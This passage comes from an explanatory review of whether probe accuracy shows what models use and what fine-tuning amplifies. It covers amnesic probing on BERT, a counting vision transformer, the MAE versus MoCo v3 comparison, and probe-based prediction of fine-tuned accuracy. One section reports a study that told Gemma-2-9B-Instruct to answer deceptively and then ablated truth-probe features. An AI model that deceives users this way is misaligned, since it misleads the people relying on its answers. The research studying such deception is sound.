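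Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to word prediction, but with only six properties, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The damage from removing different properties is also hard to compare, because removing grammatical relations deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as harmful. The experiment shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property, but it can't show how often accurately decoded properties go unused.

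BERT may also use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing phrase boundaries at the last layer lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The middle layers mattered most for these properties. A feature can therefore matter to the model even if it is unused at the probed layer.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original deletion method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than the original method did, so the original method failed this control, while the newer methods always passed it. These results don't undermine the general idea of amnesic probing, but they make the exact numbers in the table less reliable.

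Even a perfect deletion would test only whether the model uses a feature now, while the forecast is about what fine-tuning will strengthen. A feature that BERT ignores when it predicts words might become important in a task that depends on it, as the backtracking direction did in Llama. To confirm a false alarm, researchers would have to fine-tune the model on a task in which the feature helps and then repeat the deletion.

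### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe matter to the model's behavior. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation h into features from a dictionary of 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, then h is roughly the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, and the probe's output is

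w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. They made a second ranking from gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

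| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment with the probe was a poor guide because it doesn't reflect how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an average activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an average activation of 5 adds 1.5. The features in the fourth row were selected using both numbers, and removing them changed the most answers.

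The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affected behavior. The features that contributed most to the probe's output also had the largest effect on the answers. These results are a good reason not to explain a probe by listing the features that resemble its weights, but they are much weaker evidence that accurate probes read features the model doesn't use.

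Tiwari and colleagues also take the direction of the flips as evidence of a causal effect, because 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements in this test, so the flips affected 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a less lopsided result. The main experiment also covers just one model and one layer.

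A probe's direction can combine features the model relies on with others that have little effect. Fine-tuning might strengthen only some of these features. Someone who tracked only the combined direction would then see modest amplification and could not tell which features were responsible.

### Counting squares and rectangles

Both kinds of error can occur in a single model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count 1 to 10 objects in simple images, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps an activation for each one, plus one for an extra position, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image for the final answer.

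To test which activations affected the count, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one image into its run on another. For example, they copied the square's activation from the run on an image containing a square and a rectangle into the run on an image containing only the square. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square is in both images.

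Linear probes could recover the total count only weakly from object patches in those layers. In the final layers, their accuracy on object patches exceeded 90%, but patching there no longer changed the answer. Similarly, probes could decode the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention reads from the object patches in the middle layers and then stops. This explains the final layers fairly well, because once the CLS token has the necessary information, a patch can still contain the count but have no route to the output. Patching a single object also leaves the other patches unchanged, so a lack of effect might be partly because those patches contain the same information.

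The weak probe scores in the middle layers probably mean that object patches carry only a rough version of the count. Copying the rectangle from a three-object image into an image with the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The general pattern was the same across 20 pairs of images.

Someone who probed the object patches and picked the most accurate layer would choose activations that had stopped affecting the answer and pass over the middle layers, where the patches did affect it. Choosing a layer by accuracy doesn't always fail, since Mehri and Schütze did so and their forecast still worked well. The counting model had finished fine-tuning before anyone probed it, so the experiment shows how a probe can mislead but doesn't test a forecast.

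### Lower probe accuracy, better results after fine-tuning

The best-known failed forecast comes from image models. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) compares its pretraining method, MAE, with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. MAE hides 75% of each image's patches and trains the model to fill in the missing pixels. MoCo v3 trains the model to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and different activations to different images.

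The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, for two model sizes. The MoCo v3 figures also appear in the method's own paper, *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021).

| Model | Pretraining | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) | MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| ViT-L (304 million parameters) | MAE | 75.8% | 85.9% |
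| | MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |

At both sizes, MAE did worse with a linear probe and better after full fine-tuning. The two papers used different fine-tuning settings, which might account for some of MAE's lead after fine-tuning. But He and colleagues also compared the ViT-L models after retraining only the last few of their 24 blocks. MAE was ahead whenever they retrained at least one block, and it led by 2.6 points when they retrained four.

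Nonlinear features can produce this reversal. Suppose a model represents each image with two numbers, x and y, each either 1 or −1. Cats have matching numbers, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and dogs have opposite ones, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), and no straight boundary classifies more than three of the four points correctly. A single nonlinear step can separate them by computing |x + y|, which is 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog. A linear probe on frozen activations can't compute this, but fine-tuning can build the step into the existing layers.

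Partial fine-tuning results from He and colleagues support this explanation. In their standard ViT-L, retraining only the last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Retraining half of that block, the small neural network applied to each patch, gave 79.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 84.9%, so a small amount of nonlinear processing recovered most of the difference.

The last layers of MAE's encoder may also be specialized for reconstructing pixels rather than for recognition. During pretraining, a separate decoder turns the encoder's activations back into pixels. When this decoder had one block instead of eight, probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed (from 84.9% to 84.8%). "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" argues that without a deep decoder, the encoder's last layers have to prepare for reconstruction. Fine-tuning can adapt those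 layers to recognition.

They describe the two scores as largely uncorrelated, which seems too strong. Across the 19 settings in their main experiments, the correlation is about 0.5, or about 0.35 without the setting that fine-tuned worst. Probe accuracy varied by 14 points across these settings, but fine-tuned accuracy varied by less than 3.

In the cat and dog example, the low probe score would correctly indicate that the base model has no direction that separates the classes, so fine-tuning would create a new direction instead of amplifying an existing one. But the score would not imply that the base model lacks the information or will struggle to learn the task.

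### Newer vision models

Training with hidden patches can still give high probe scores. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists several later masked methods that reach about 80% with a linear probe on ViT-B, above MoCo v3. Some of them learn to match features from the image-caption model CLIP instead of raw pixels. MAE's low score therefore seems to come mainly from what it has to predict.

Some newer masked models still have low scores. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026), linear probes on averaged patch activations reached 81.1% for DINOv2, 76.8% for DINOv3, 75.0% for I-JEPA, 63.1% for CAPI and 50.6% for MAE. The models differ in size and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. MAE's score is also 17 points below the one He and colleagues reported for a ViT-B, which suggests that the probing method matters a lot.

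One reason is that a masked model spreads information across its patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tests probes that learn how to weight the patches before applying a linear classifier. A plain average can dilute a signal that is present in only a few patches, as it probably did with the planted word "walnut" in the study of 37 text features. Some misses may therefore result from averaging rather than from a nonlinear feature.

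Fine-tuned accuracy remains high for newer predictive methods. *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict each patch's representation from the patches before it. After fine-tuning, the model scored 83.8% with ViT-B and 85.3% with ViT-L, close to MAE. Repeating the 2021 comparison would require linear and fine-tuned scores for both models under the same conditions, which these newer figures don't provide. They show that some newer models still have low linear scores, but not that after fine-tuning they overtake models with higher linear scores.

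Two smaller results fit the nonlinear-feature explanation. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that retraining only the last block of a masked autoencoder (MAE) came within 2% of the best accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) reports that, with very little data, MAE did poorly with linear probes but better with a nonlinear classifier. Even then its AUC was 0.603, which is close to chance, and the paper treats such gains only as a source of hypotheses.

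A developer also needs enough labeled data to benefit from nonlinear features. In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), retraining the last block of the largest MAE model on a few labeled images caused severe overfitting, and accuracy was no better than chance. A linear classifier on frozen features was the only workable choice, so its accuracy was the relevant measure in that setting.

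### Predicting a model's accuracy from three probes

The best counterevidence to the masked autoencoder result comes from language models. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz used probe scores to predict a model's accuracy after fine-tuning. They started with five models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, and made damaged copies of four of them by further training on scrambled text. This gave them 25 models with a wide range of ability.

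Researchers probed several models for seven properties, such as tense and whether the subject was singular, at each of 12 layers, which gave 84 scores per model. For each of six tasks, including judging sentiment and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, they chose the three scores that best predicted fine-tuned accuracy in a linear regression. Compared with a regression on three random numbers, the chosen scores reduced the prediction error by 42% to 81%.

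Probing also took much less compute than fine-tuning. It used 0.7 GPU-hours and 1.3 CPU-hours, while fine-tuning on the six tasks used about 30 GPU-hours.

The error reductions are probably overstated. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and Zhu and colleagues reported the best combination for each task. With only 25 models, some combinations will predict well by luck. Cross-validation doesn't fix this, because they chose the best combination by its cross-validated error. A fairer baseline would search through equally many sets of random numbers. Regressions that used all 12 layers of one property, without this search, reduced the error by an average of 38% to 43%, so the scores seem to contain some information.

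The damaged copies also make the task easier, because training on scrambled text harms many abilities at once and can therefore lower probe scores and fine-tuned accuracy together. Predicting how several undamaged models rank would be harder, as Yang and Park found with their 278 runs.

Even if the predictions were perfect, they would answer a different question from the one the forecast asks. Suppose two models have these scores:

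| | Probe for tense | Probe for subject number | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Zhu and colleagues' method compares the rows. It fits a relationship in which models with higher probe scores tend to do better after fine-tuning, so it predicts that A will beat B. The amplification forecast compares the columns within one row, and predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen tense more than subject number in model A, provided that both help with the task. Model A could reach 80% by amplifying either feature, or by using something else.

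A probe score can be useful for comparing models even if the fine-tuned model never uses the feature. For example, good pretraining may make tense easy to decode and also help a model judge whether two questions match. The probe score for tense would then predict accuracy on question matching because both depend on the quality of pretraining.

The masked autoencoder comparison has the same limitation. MAE overtook MoCo v3 in accuracy after fine-tuning, which is evidence against ranking image models by their linear probe scores. But "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" did not track individual directions through fine-tuning, so its results can't show which features fine-tuning amplified in either model.
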